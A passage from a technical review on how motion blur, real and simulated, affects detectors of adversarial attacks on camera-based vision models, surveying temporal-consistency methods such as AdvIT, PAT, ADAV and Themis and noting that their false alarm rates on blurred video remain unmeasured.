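### What synthetic blur leaves out

Sayed and Brostow applied one blur kernel to the whole image, so their method can't reproduce scenes in which some objects blur more than others. They point out that doing so would require depth information. Methods that build blur from neighbouring video frames, like the one Hu and colleagues used, can capture some of this variation, but they still start with sharp frames.

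Synthetic and real blur also differ in noise, which matters especially for adversarial detectors. Much of a camera's noise arises as the sensor records and reads out the light, so it is not smeared along with the scene. Blurring a finished photograph smears its noise too, making the synthetic image less noisy than the sharp original, whereas a real blurred frame taken at dusk is usually noisier than a sharp one taken at noon. An adversarial detector that looks for fine detail would find very little in the synthetic image and much more in the real frame. It could therefore raise almost no false alarms in a test on synthetic blur but many on the road.

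## Evidence from unedited video and real camera blur

Testing on real footage avoids the gaps in a simulation, but the experimenter no longer controls what changes between frames. When a car with a camera turns, the scene blurs, new objects come into view, the light changes and everything moves to a different part of the image. None of the studies of real footage below ran an adversarial-input detector either; they measured object detectors, classifiers or the blur itself.

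### Neighbouring frames that look the same

Vision models can recognise an object in one video frame and miss it in the next, although a person sees no difference between the two. Two teams measured this in 2019 and got very different results.

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took a random anchor frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds each way). Fast movement can make even frames this close look different, so four trained reviewers compared each neighbouring frame with its anchor. They discarded about a fifth of the pairs because of significant motion, a new background, a significant change in blur or a wrong label.

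The score then takes the worst of the remaining neighbours:

$$\text{worst-frame accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{b \,\in\, \mathcal{N}(a_i)} L(f(b), y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(a_i)$ is the set of frames similar to anchor $a_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $L$ is 1 if the model $f$ misclassifies a frame and 0 otherwise. A set of twenty frames counts as a failure if the model gets even one wrong. Accuracy under attack has the same definition, except that the set contains every image within the perturbation budget.

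The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, fell from 67.5% on the anchor frames to 52.5% on the worst frames of one video collection, and from 57.0% to 43.8% on a second collection, taken from YouTube. The most accurate classifier of 2019 had extra training on video frames but still fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on the first collection and from 92.9% to 84.7% on the second. The median losses were 16 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

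Object detectors did no better. Two versions of Faster R-CNN lost 14.0 and 12.5 points of mAP, and R-FCN's fell from 79.4 to 63.7. When Shankar and colleagues scored only the boxes and ignored the class names, the models still lost 10.6 to 12.4 points, so they were misplacing or missing boxes as well as mislabeling objects.

The review removed blurry anchor frames and neighbours whose blur had changed, which makes this a fair test of flicker but a poor test of blur. Restoring the discarded frames lowered the best classifier's worst-frame accuracy by about six points on both collections. Some of those frames had wrong labels or new backgrounds, so we can't attribute the six-point drop to blur.

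### Why the two studies disagree

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) used the same YouTube collection in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*. They took the five frames before and five after each anchor frame, at 15 frames a second, and measured how often a classifier that classified the anchor correctly also classified a given neighbour correctly. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best classifiers in that study lost only about 3% for frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

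Most of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Suppose a classifier has a 3% chance of getting any one neighbour wrong. If its mistakes were independent, the share of 20-frame sets with at least one mistake would be

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\%$$

If instead the same 3% of videos failed on every frame, the share would be 3%. Real mistakes cluster somewhat, and the losses Shankar and colleagues found lie between these extremes. Two classifiers can have the same score on Gu and colleagues' measure but very different worst-frame scores, depending on whether their mistakes fall in a few videos or many.

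Gu and colleagues also had nobody check their frames, so fast movement could have caused part of the 3%. Missing labels could have contributed too. Shankar and colleagues had to add labels to 41% of the anchors they accepted from this collection, and without those labels a classifier that switched to naming another object in view would count as wrong. Both faults would tend to make Gu and colleagues' figure too large, so they can't explain why it was smaller. A reviewed version of the same test would probably have found an even smaller drop, though review reduced the loss in Shankar and colleagues' own data by only 1 to 2 points.

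An adversarial detector's false alarms need to be measured both per frame and per stretch of video. The per-frame rate is an average, like Gu and colleagues' score. But if a single alarm makes a car hand control to the driver, the chance of at least one alarm in a stretch matters more, and it can be many times higher than the per-frame rate.

### What changes from frame to frame

Gu and colleagues also compared pixels in 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart. The largest pixel change in each pair averaged 213 on the scale of 0 to 255. An edge that moves by one pixel can cause a change this large by turning a dark pixel light. Only 1.6% of the pairs stayed within 16 levels, a generous limit for an adversarial perturbation. Among pairs where the classifier went from right to wrong, fewer than 0.01% stayed within that limit. Natural mistakes on video therefore involve far larger pixel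 changes than digital attacks do, and a large difference from the previous frame is not a sign of tampering.

Synthetic blur was a weak guide to how models behave on such video. Across 24 trained models, Gu and colleagues found that robustness to neighbouring frames correlated at 0.97 with robustness to small image shifts and 0.96 with robustness to changes in colour saturation, but only 0.50 with robustness to Gaussian blur. Shankar and colleagues tested training on degraded images. On the first collection, ResNet-50's accuracy drop was 15.0 points without blur training, 15.2 after training with Gaussian blur and 18.7 after training with defocus blur, which also lowered its worst-frame accuracy from 52.5% to 47.6%. Neither study used synthetic motion blur, and most of the frames were probably fairly sharp, so the results may reflect small movements more than smearing.

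These networks are now old. Shankar and colleagues added CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, for the published version in 2021. CLIP lost only 6.1 and 6.7 points on the two collections, the best result of any accurate model in the study, but its error rate still more than doubled on both. *Instant Video Models* (2025) refines the definitions by measuring the smoothness of a model's outputs over time separately from their accuracy, since outputs can be steady but wrong. It gives sensor noise, compression, rain and snow as examples of corruptions that can damage both.

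### A walking robot

Legged robots jolt their cameras with every step. *LOVON* (Peng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for sending such robots to find objects, tested how this affects the object detector YOLO11. A robot approached a backpack, a chair or a person at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 metres per second, with the target always in view and the camera delivering about 15 frames a second. The detector's confidence fluctuated widely, and in many frames YOLO11 failed to recognise the target.

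The remedy was a filter that rejects blurred frames. It converts each frame to greyscale and applies the Laplacian, which responds strongly where brightness changes abruptly between neighbouring pixels. If the variance of the result is below 150, the filter treats the frame as blurred and substitutes the last clear one. Peng and colleagues report that this raised the share of usable frames by about 15%, or 25% when they also averaged the confidence scores over time.

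The search times show the practical effect more clearly. With the filter, a robot took 33 seconds instead of 83 to reach a backpack six metres away, and 31 instead of 45 to reach a chair. For a person, who was easy to detect, the time stayed at about 26 seconds. Blur therefore slowed the robot considerably when the target was hard to detect. But the steps that blurred the frames also changed the camera's angle and distance, and Peng and colleagues did not measure blur length, so the trial can't show how much confidence drops for a given amount of blur.

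It is tempting to put such a filter in front of an adversarial detector, so that it never sees a blurred frame. A digital attack could defeat this. The usual form of the Laplacian adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 8 levels up or down at random, the variance rises by

$$(4^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2) \times 8^2 = 1{,}280$$

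which is more than eight times the threshold. Real perturbations are less random than this, but many would still make a badly blurred frame pass as a clear one. So would ordinary sensor noise, which adds 180 if its standard deviation is 3 levels.

If the last clear frame contained an attack, substituting it for blurred frames would send the attack to the object detector repeatedly until the blur ended. An old frame also matches the current scene less well when the camera moves faster. The robot moves less than 5 centimetres between frames at its top test speed, whereas a car at 50 kilometres per hour with the same camera would move almost a metre.

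### Simulated and real blur side by side

Infrared cameras that watch for drones blur the image when they turn to follow one. In *Blur-Robust Detection via Feature Restoration*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) directly compare simulated and real blur of this kind. They built a benchmark, IRBlurUAV, with 30,000 pairs of sharp and artificially blurred images and 4,118 images with real motion blur. Their simulation follows Sayed and Brostow's method but uses straight camera paths of random length and direction. They trained object detectors only on the simulated images, then tested them on both simulated and real blur.

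The table gives average precision, out of 100, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. JFD3, the researchers' own model, learns to restore the features of a blurred image instead of its appearance. DREB-Net also combines deblurring with detection.

| Object detector | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| JFD3 | 76.7 | 62.3 |
| D-FINE | 72.2 | 51.4 |
| RT-DETR | 71.6 | 48.0 |
| DREB-Net | 71.0 | 52.0 |
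| Deblurring, then D-FINE | 66.0 | 43.7 |

Every model lost between 14 and 24 points on real blur, even though it had trained on simulated blur. D-FINE fell from 34.7 to 15.1 on the stricter score, which averages over ten overlap thresholds, indicating that many of the boxes it still found were badly placed. The models' ranking changed little. These results suggest that a simulation can help researchers choose between methods but gives a poor estimate of how well the chosen one will work.

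The real images have no sharp versions, which limits the comparison. They may show smaller drones or more cluttered backgrounds, in which case some of the loss is not caused by blur. An adversarial-detector test designed the same way would also have this weakness.

Wang, Fang and colleagues also trained a version of DEIM, another object detector, on sharp images alone. It scored 0.7 on simulated blur, compared with 65.4 after training on blurred images. This is a much larger drop than on COCO photographs, probably because a distant drone in infrared is a small, faint shape with little texture.

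The study also measured how much blur changes early features, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical inputs. Without feature restoration, the similarity between the features of sharp images and those of their blurred copies was 0.60 at the first stage of the backbone and 0.52 at the next. Pathak and colleagues' two-dimensional plots had shown little or no separation under motion blur, so comparing features directly seems to be the more sensitive test. Even without an attack, blur would substantially change the features used by a feature-distance score computed from these layers.

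### How real blur differs from a single filter

Real blur often affects only part of a picture, as Nah and colleagues' walking person illustrated. *BOCCHI* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected 633 photographs of moving people, vehicles, animals and sports equipment, and had annotators outline the blurred regions by hand. The blurred regions covered 22% of the picture on average.

Such local blur would affect some adversarial detectors much more than others. In the BOCCHI photographs, the average gradient was 68.7 in sharp regions and 29.6 in blurred ones. If the blurred regions would otherwise have matched the sharp ones, blurring 22% of a picture lowers its average gradient by about 13%, to 60.1, while blurring all of it would lower the average by 57%. A score computed over the whole frame would therefore change little when only a cyclist is blurred, but a score computed from the features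 inside the cyclist's box would depend almost entirely on blurred pixels. Tests that blur the whole frame could thus overstate the problem for whole-frame scores.

Low gradients don't reliably indicate blur either. A quarter of the sharp area in these photographs had gradients below about 20, which is less than the average for blurred regions, because clear sky and plain walls have little detail even in a sharp picture. The LOVON filter could therefore misclassify a sharp view of a blank wall as blurred.

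Blur also depends on how the object moves. A straight filter represents movement at constant speed in one direction. In *Retrieval Robust to Object Motion Blur* (2024), the researchers moved 35 objects in front of a high-speed camera and found that the objects accelerated and followed curved paths, unlike those in their synthetic training data. An object that slows down during the exposure leaves a smear that is denser at one end.

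### Recording blur with a sharp reference

Researchers who want both real blur and a sharp version of the same scene can't get them from one camera, because it can't take a long and a short exposure at the same moment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Real-World Deep Local Motion Deblurring*, used a beam splitter to send the same view to two synchronised cameras. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMoBlur*, object that this is expensive and leaves the two pictures slightly misaligned.

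The cheaper method is to average frames of high-speed video, as Nah and colleagues did. *Deblurring in the Wild* (Majumder, Al Radi and colleagues, 2025) used it to make over 42,000 pairs of blurred and sharp images from smartphone footage at 240 frames a second. However, the average misses any motion that happens while the shutter is closed between frames. For example, an object moving at 2,400 pixels per second travels 10 pixels per frame at 240 frames a second. If the shutter is open half the time, each frame records a 5-pixel smear and misses the next 5 pixels. The average is then a row of separate smears, whereas a real long exposure would record one continuous smear.

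Yu and colleagues reduced these gaps with a programmable industrial camera. The *OMoBlur* project page lists an exposure ratio of 98%, which would shrink the 5-pixel gap in the example to 0.2 pixels. The dataset has 20,000 sets, each with a blurred image, a sharp one and a map of the blurred region, all filmed against static backgrounds. The blurred images are still composites of several exposures, but the exposures are very close together. The gaps matter for adversarial detectors because they add regular fine detail where blur should have removed it. A detector sensitive to fine detail might therefore flag simulated blur but not real blur.

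### Dependence on the camera

Blur also varies with the lens, the sensor and the camera's image processing. According to *RealVDeblur* (2026), camera shake and defocus often occur together, and computer-rendered images lack both noise and camera processing. That processing usually includes sharpening and noise reduction, which alter fine detail after the exposure, as a digital attack would.

Chen and colleagues tested whether programs that locate blur still work on pictures from other sources. They used 572 new images from four collections and measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own program, trained on the beam-splitter photographs of Li and colleagues, scored 0.930 on similar pictures and 0.563 on the new images. Trained on BOCCHI, which includes five makes of camera, it scored 0.850 and 0.610. The researchers suggest that the drop came from differences between cameras, in how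 annotators drew the outlines, and in how much of each picture was blurred. They did not separate these effects, so the share due to the camera is unknown.

This is a problem for measuring blur first and then choosing a matching threshold or set of reference frames for the adversarial detector, because the blur measurement might itself fail on an unfamiliar camera. Speed is a lesser obstacle. Chen and colleagues' program processes only one frame per second, but a faster network in their comparison handled 134 frames per second and scored 0.799 on BOCCHI.

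### A parallel from AI-generated images

The task most like adversarial detection for which someone has measured the effect of motion blur is recognising AI-generated pictures. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *DINO-Detect*, tested several such programs on photographs and generated images from social media, first in their original form and then with added blur. Averaged over pictures from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, their accuracies in per cent were:

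| Program | Original images | Blurred copies |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (AllGen version) | 84.8 | 61.8 |
| NPR | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| CLIP | 79.1 | 50.0 |
| UnivFD | 73.6 | 52.9 |
| DINO-Detect | 95.6 | 88.4 |

The four older programs lost between 21 and 29 points, while DINO-Detect lost about 7. It trains one network to give the same answers on blurred images that another network gives on the sharp originals.

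Shen and colleagues also built a test set with natural blur. Half of it is real photographs and video frames blurred by movement, and the other half is 3,500 pictures generated from prompts that included motion blur. Six existing programs scored between 42.7% and 70.8% on it, and DINO-Detect scored 81.0%. The set has no sharp versions of these images, so the scores don't show how much the blur reduced accuracy. Only the real half contains blur from a camera, since an image generator just imitates it.

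Blur probably affects adversarial detectors in a similar way. Image generators leave faint traces in the fine detail of a picture, and many programs that detect generated images rely on those traces. Blur removes fine detail from both real and generated pictures, so these programs have little left to tell them apart. FeatureLens and Corbino's gradient-based method use the same kind of detail to detect attacks.

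In the social-media test, the blur weakened traces that were already in the picture, as it would weaken a printed patch. The comparison fails for a perturbation added to a camera's data stream, because it is added after the blur. The blur doesn't weaken this perturbation, which may even stand out more against a smooth background.

These accuracy figures also don't separate false alarms from misses. A program that scores 50% on a set of blurred pictures, half fake and half genuine, may be labeling all of them fake or all of them genuine.

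## Experiments with detectors of attacked video frames

The programs that recognise AI-generated pictures examine each image alone. An adversarial detector on a camera can also use the neighbouring frames, which show nearly the same scene a fraction of a second earlier or later. If the object detector finds a pedestrian in one frame, nobody in the next, and the pedestrian again in the third, its output for the middle frame is suspect. The adversarial detector can flag this inconsistency without knowing how the attack works or what is really in the scene.

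The simplest check compares labels between frames. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) detects attacked videos from the consistency between adjacent frames. Thakur and Li (2022) describe its rule in *PAT* as flagging a frame whose label differs from those of its neighbours, and list an AUROC of 0.77 for it on attacked videos of human actions. Such a rule would also flag harmless label changes, since models often give different labels to frames that look the same to a person.

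A printed patch gives these checks fewer signs of an attack than a digital perturbation does. An attacker who alters frames digitally usually computes a new perturbation for each one, and its effect depends on the exact position of the pixels. A patch on a road sign moves with the sign and can cause the same wrong answer in every frame. The model's output then changes only when the patch comes into view or stops working.

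### Predicting a frame from earlier ones

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, compare each frame with a prediction of it made from earlier frames. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one, that is, how far each pixel has moved across the image. A neural network called FlowNet does this.
2. Add a small random error to the flow, so that an attacker cannot anticipate the prediction exactly.
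3. Move the pixels of the earlier frame along the flow. The result is a "pseudo frame", a guess at what the current frame should look like.
4. Run the model on both the pseudo frame and the real current frame.
5. Measure how much the two outputs disagree, and flag the current frame if the disagreement is high.

In symbols, the pseudo frame is

$$\hat{X}_t = \mathrm{warp}\big(X_{t-i},\; R(X_{t-i}, X_t) + \alpha\big)$$

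where $X_t$ is the current frame, $X_{t-i}$ is the frame $i$ steps earlier, $R$ estimates the flow and $\alpha$ is the random error. The current frame affects the pseudo frame only through the flow. Every pixel value comes from the earlier frame, so the current frame's perturbation does not carry over. If the attacker altered the earlier frame as well, moving its pixels probably damages that perturbation.

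The measure of disagreement depends on the task. For object detection, Xiao and colleagues take each box in the pseudo frame, find its largest overlap with any box in the real frame, and average the results. An attack that hides a pedestrian in the real frame lowers this average. The average does not fall if an attack only changes class names, which the measure ignores, or only adds false boxes to the real frame, because the comparison starts from the boxes in the pseudo frame.

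Xiao and colleagues tested the method on object detection, human pose estimation, action recognition and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel), and detected more than 95% of attacked frames. For segmentation, pose and object detection, the AUROC was 0.97 to 1.00 in every setting of the main comparison. It was lowest for an attack on the "person" class of an object detector, when the attacker had also altered the earlier frames and the method used only one of them. Using five earlier frames raised the AUROC to 1.00. Each check took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, so only the fastest versions could keep up with 30 frames a second.

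Larger perturbations were harder to detect. For object detection with one earlier frame, the AUROC fell from 0.983 at a perturbation budget of 2 to 0.883 at 16 and 0.835 at 32, although using five earlier frames raised the AUROC at 32 to 0.952. This may be because a large perturbation in an earlier frame carries over into the pseudo frame, making both outputs wrong in the same way. The detection rate hardly changed when Xiao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the method. This attacker optimised each perturbation to fool the model on the real frame and the pseudo frames at once, averaging over 30 random errors in the flow.

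The pseudo frames did not have to be accurate at the pixel level, as long as the model gave a similar answer on them. For object detection, they differed from the real frames by a root-mean-square error of 0.069 with one earlier frame and 0.104 with five. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as seems likely, that is about 18 and 27 brightness levels. For segmentation, the method still caught every attack when Xiao and colleagues added enough random error to the flow to put the pseudo frames off by about 41 levels.

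This is mildly encouraging for blur, which would also make pseudo frames less accurate. But the supplement to *AdvIT* breaks down its results by task, attack, target, strength and number of earlier frames, not by speed of movement or amount of blur. So the near-perfect scores don't show how often the method flags benign frames from a shaking camera.

### Training on artificial noise

Optical flow takes time to compute, so Thakur and Li replaced it with plain arithmetic. Their method, PAT, averages the frames before and after the current one and subtracts the current frame:

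$$X_t^{\text{tr}} = \frac{X_{t-1} + X_{t+1}}{2} - X_t$$

They call the result a transition frame. A static background is the same in all three frames, so it cancels out. A perturbation in the current frame remains, without the colours and textures that would otherwise hide it.

Thakur and Li trained their network on clean transition frames and on copies with random Gaussian noise added, which they labeled adversarial. They used no actual attacks in training, to avoid depending on any particular one. For each frame, they drew a new noise standard deviation between 0.0001 and 0.05. The upper limit is about 13 levels on the 0 to 255 scale if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

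Thakur and Li tested PAT on videos of human actions (UCF-101) and hand gestures (20BN-Jester). One attack altered only some of the frames (9 of 40 on UCF-101 and 4 of 16 on Jester), and the other altered all of them. On UCF-101, PAT classified about 84% of frames correctly under either attack. A video counted as attacked if at least three of its frames raised an alarm. By this rule, PAT detected 93% of videos with the first attack and 88% with the second. On Jester, it classified 76% of frames correctly and detected 81% of videos under the first attack. The AUROC on UCF-101 was 0.94 for both attacks together and 0.976 for the first attack alone, about the same as the 0.97 that Thakur and Li list for AdvIT.

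Both parts of the method were necessary. With ordinary frames instead of transition frames, the network did little better than guessing, at 51% to 52%. With noise strength fixed at 0.01, it classified 80% of frames correctly under the first attack but only 65% under the second.

The arithmetic depends on what Thakur and Li call "small and continuous motion". Suppose instead that a camera pans across gravel whose pixels vary independently by a typical 20 levels, and the scene moves 20 pixels between frames. The three frames then contribute unrelated patterns, which combine into noise of about 24 levels in the transition frame. If all three frames have a 10-pixel blur, the noise is only about 8 levels. If the current frame is sharp and its neighbours are blurred, it is about 20. In every case, the noise is at least as strong as much of what PAT was trained to classify as adversarial, even though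 no frame has been attacked. Movement alone causes the problem, and equal blur across the frames reduces it. The number of false alarms would depend on how much fast movement the clean training videos contained, which the published results do not show.

Poor light could have a similar effect. Sensor noise differs from frame to frame, so it doesn't cancel out. Noise of 3 levels in each frame becomes about 3.7 levels in the transition frame, well inside the range PAT learned to flag.

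Changes in brightness are another natural shift that resembles an attack. Pony (2021), in *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks*, describes an attack that adds a uniform colour shift to each frame, and notes that lighting changes often do the same in natural videos. Blur doesn't affect this attack, because blurring a uniform colour leaves it unchanged. A frame 5 levels brighter than its neighbours gives the same transition frame whether an attacker or a faulty street lamp brightened it.

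### Comparing the boxes

A score for object detectors has to compare whole sets of boxes. *Weighted Average Precision* (Chai, Lu and Velipasalar, 2021), presented at the image-processing conference ICIP, proposes such a score. It uses feature squeezing, comparing the boxes found in a frame with those found in a copy of that frame with fewer brightness levels, and does not compare one frame with the next.

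The score groups the boxes into those that match, those missing from the copy and those found only in the copy. For each group, it adds up the areas that disagree and the differences in confidence. Because it measures area, losing a distant pedestrian counts for less than losing a nearby lorry, whereas mAP treats all boxes alike. This should help with blur, which affects small objects most.

Time enters only in the last step. A car's tracking software remembers an object for several frames after the object detector loses it, so an attack has to succeed several times in a row to matter. Chai and colleagues therefore raise an alarm only if the score $D_i$ exceeds the threshold $\mu$ in all of $R$ consecutive frames:

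$$I = \prod_{i=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}[D_i > \mu]$$

They set $R$ to 3. A three-second turn produces 90 frames at 30 frames a second, so this rule would suppress isolated flicker but not alarms caused by a long blur.

On frames from two driving datasets, the new score was more accurate than existing ones in 38 of 40 single-frame settings, and the three-frame version was the most accurate for every attack. An earlier paper with the same title, by Li and Velipasalar (2020), gives figures for a similar design. That design's accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 72.1% with single frames to 85.4% with three consecutive frames. The true gain may be smaller, because another table in the paper gives the single-frame version about 84% at the same setting. If half the test frames were attacked, an accuracy of 85.4% means that the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to about 29%. The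 paper does not report the two rates separately, and its introduction still has the placeholder "x%" for the false alarm rate.

Li and Velipasalar also counted Gaussian noise and brightness changes as attacks, which the three-frame version identified with about 74% accuracy. Both can occur naturally when a camera films at dusk, and flagging them as attacks would then be a false alarm.

### Half a second of dashcam video

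*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a system that compares different frames. It is designed to detect patches that make all or most objects disappear from an object detector's output. ADAV computes the mean squared difference between the current output of YOLOv5s, which consists of 25,200 candidate boxes, and the output half a second earlier. The difference averaged 25.5 for two clean frames, with a standard deviation of 6.2, and 46.9 when one of the frames contained a patch, with a standard deviation of 4.7.

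Mu tested ADAV on 240,000 frames from 100 real dashcam videos and copies of them with a moving patch pasted in. For large patches, it caught 95% of attacked frames, with a precision of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.88. These three figures imply a false alarm rate of about 19%. For small patches, ADAV caught only 52% of attacked frames, and the figures there imply the same false alarm rate.

That is between five and six false alarms a second. If the scores followed bell curves with the averages above, a threshold could keep errors of each kind to only 2% to 3%, so either the benign scores have a long tail of high values or the threshold was low for another reason. Mu chose the threshold to give the best object detection after a second stage had masked any suspicious pixels, and argues that false alarms matter less because this stage often finds nothing to mask in a clean frame. On clean videos,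 the mAP for object detection fell only from 0.46 to 0.44. However, a false-alarm rate of 19% would make the detector unusable in a system that hands control to the driver at every alarm.

The dashcam collection covers different weather and times of day, so some benign frames were probably blurred, but Mu did not count them separately. Turning the car could raise the score even without blur. A car that takes a right-angled corner in three seconds rotates 15 degrees in half a second, which shifts the scene by a quarter of the image if the camera covers 60 degrees. ADAV does not correct for this shift.

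Mu also pasted the patches onto finished frames, so they stayed sharp even where a printed patch would have blurred with the scene.

### Following a patch through the video

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents Themis, a system that aims to keep the object detector working during an attack. Themis covers the adversarial patch and runs the object detector on the rest of the frame. It handles only patch attacks because Han and colleagues consider attacks computed separately for each frame impractical in the physical world.

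Themis searches for adversarial patches by examining responses in the first layer of the object detector. Han and colleagues recorded the locations of the 200 strongest responses in each of 12,000 images. These responses formed a single cluster in about 86% of patched images and more than three clusters in about 80% of benign images. Themis covers each suspicious cluster in turn and checks whether the object detector's output changes. A large change suggests that a small region was controlling the result.

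Running the full search on every frame would be too slow, so Themis runs it only on selected key frames. Between key frames, it estimates the optical flow and moves the suspicious region along with it. Special-purpose hardware reuses calculations for unchanged parts of the image.

Covering the strongest cluster let the object detector find 72.8% of attacked objects, up from 17.9%. The share of benign objects it found fell slightly, to 97.4%, so covering a region rarely hides a benign object. That figure isn't a false alarm rate for frames, however. With the whole system running, the average mAP under attack rose from 0.03 to 0.66.

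Partial blur could mislead the search. When a camera follows a passing car, the car stays sharp and the street behind it smears. The strongest first-layer responses would then cluster on the car, as they do on a patch, and covering the car would change the output. Blur on a printed patch weakens the responses to it, so they may fall out of the top 200. Han and colleagues tested neither case.

### Where blur could break a consistency check

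None of these studies measured how blur affects the individual steps of AdvIT or Themis, so the effects described here are inferences from how the methods work.

Steady blur need not cause trouble, because if the earlier and current frames are equally blurred, the pseudo frame is too, and the model should give similar answers on the pseudo frame and the current frame. The risk comes when the amount of blur changes, such as at the start and end of a turn, over a pothole, or when the camera switches to a longer exposure under a bridge.

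Optical flow might fail first. Estimating it means matching points between frames, and Han and colleagues note that the usual methods assume an object keeps the same brightness from one frame to the next. A thin pole that is dark in a sharp frame and a faint smear in the next breaks that assumption. If the flow is wrong by $e$ pixels sideways, an object $w$ pixels wide ends up in the wrong place in the pseudo frame, and its box overlaps the true one by

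$$\frac{w-e}{w+e}$$

With an error of 5 pixels, this is 0.78 for a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 0.33 for one 10 pixels wide. Themis would have a related problem because it would cover the wrong part of the image and leave some of the patch exposed.

Even perfect optical flow would not give a good pseudo frame when blur changes between frames, because shifting pixels to new positions does not blur or sharpen them. Suppose the last frame was sharp and the current one is blurred. The pseudo frame is then sharp, so the object detector finds a distant pedestrian in it but misses the same pedestrian in the real frame. AdvIT's overlap measure cannot distinguish this from an attack that hides people from the detector.

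Unstable boxes are also a problem in ordinary driving video, without any attack. In *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024) followed pedestrians near a self-driving car. In one sequence, the object detector lost a pedestrian about 2.25 seconds before a possible collision, just as the optical flow inside the pedestrian's box changed suddenly. They suggest that such changes may come from something blocking the view, and use them to find missed pedestrians. A consistency check would probably raise an alarm at these moments, when both the flow and the boxes become unreliable.

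When a sharp frame follows a blurred one, the pseudo frame is blurred and may contain few boxes. Pedestrians who reappear in the real frame do not lower AdvIT's score, because AdvIT checks only boxes from the pseudo frame. This avoids a false alarm but could also hide an attack. If blur has already removed a pedestrian from the pseudo frame, the score does not drop when an attacker removes the same pedestrian from the sharp frame. Using several earlier frames helps only if one of them is sharp. ADAV's symmetric measure would respond to the reappearing pedestrians and could do so for half a second after a turn, until sharp frames replaced the blurred ones it uses for comparison.

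AdvIT worked despite large errors in the flow, which suggests that some of these problems may be mild. But those errors were random and added to every frame, whereas blur is concentrated in particular moments, when several steps can fail at once.

### When blur is one of the attacks

*AD²* includes the only direct test of a sharp frame following a blurred one. One of its three attacks uses sound waves to disturb the motion sensors of a camera's image stabiliser, which then blurs the picture. The researchers imitated the effect by blurring images in CARLA, a driving simulator. The other two attacks added ghost objects or coloured strips.

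On a 1.1-kilometre route, the driving program Transfuser scored 100 out of 100 without an attack and 0.13 when the attack blurred every frame. Blurring one frame in 11, about twice a second, reduced the score to 36.

The adversarial detector reduces each image to 64 numbers. It then compares the overlapping views of three cameras with each other, and the current moment with the previous one. On a route not used for training, it identified all 2,670 attacked samples and flagged none of the 1,780 benign ones. The benign samples included sharp images that followed attacked ones. This sudden return to sharpness caused no false alarms, probably because the training data also contained such pairs.

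There was no class for harmless blur, and every blurred sample in the test was an attack, so the detector only had to recognise blur. The variance of the Laplacian, a much simpler measure that was also used to reject blurred frames on the walking robot, did this almost as well. It caught every blurred sample and mistook only 0.8% of the others for blur. The detector would very likely classify a frame blurred by the car turning as an acoustic attack. The false alarm rate of zero therefore applies only to simulated driving, without a separate test of natural blur. Even in that setting, no alarms in 1,780 independent samples would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.17%, or one false alarm every 30 seconds at the simulator's 20 frames a second.

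### Damage from removing patches

A defender might try to make video checks more reliable by removing suspected patches before estimating the optical flow. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two such methods, LGS and ILP, on seven optical flow programs and real driving scenes. Both methods divide the image into overlapping blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and mark blocks where brightness changes unusually sharply. LGS then darkens the marked pixels, while ILP fills them in from their surroundings.

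The table gives results for LGS with five of the programs. The first two columns show the average error on unattacked frames, in pixels. The last two show how far an ordinary adversarial patch shifted the flow estimated outside the patch.

| Optical flow program | Error, no defence | Error with LGS | Shift under attack, no defence | Shift under attack with LGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 73.74 | 3.75 |
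| PWCNet | 13.26 | 14.61 | 2.17 | 3.34 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 0.33 | 1.45 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.42 | 0.57 | 1.30 |

Both defences increased the error on unattacked frames for all seven programs, and more than doubled it for the three most accurate. They also made every program except FlowNetC less stable under attack. FlowNetC benefited because it was exceptionally vulnerable without a defence, but an attacker who knew about the defence could undo much of the benefit. A patch designed against LGS shifted FlowNetC's flow by 23 pixels, and one designed against ILP shifted it by 55.

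The results under attack are poor because both defences judge each block relative to the strongest brightness change in the image. In an unattacked frame, they mark detail all over the scene and damage the flow. A patch with very high contrast raises the threshold for marking a block, so the defences leave the rest of the image alone and the flow there improves. The shift in the table is the difference between the flow in these two cases, so for the accurate programs it mainly measures damage to the unattacked frame. Scheurer and colleagues confirmed this with a plain checkerboard, which hardly affected the undefended programs but produced similar shifts in the defended ones.

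Partial blur could make this damage worse. If most of a frame is blurred, the few sharp objects contain the strongest brightness changes, so the defences would mark those objects first and remove the detail that an optical flow program most needs to match frames. Scheurer and colleagues did not test this.

Mu found similar harm to object detection. On clean dashcam videos, LGS reduced the mAP from 0.46 to 0.38, a much larger loss than ADAV caused. LGS did help under attack, raising the mAP from 0.22 to 0.30.

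### The missing false alarm rate

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report how often an adversarial detector flags benign video frames blurred by real movement. Without that figure, nobody can say whether the methods in this section would work on a moving camera.

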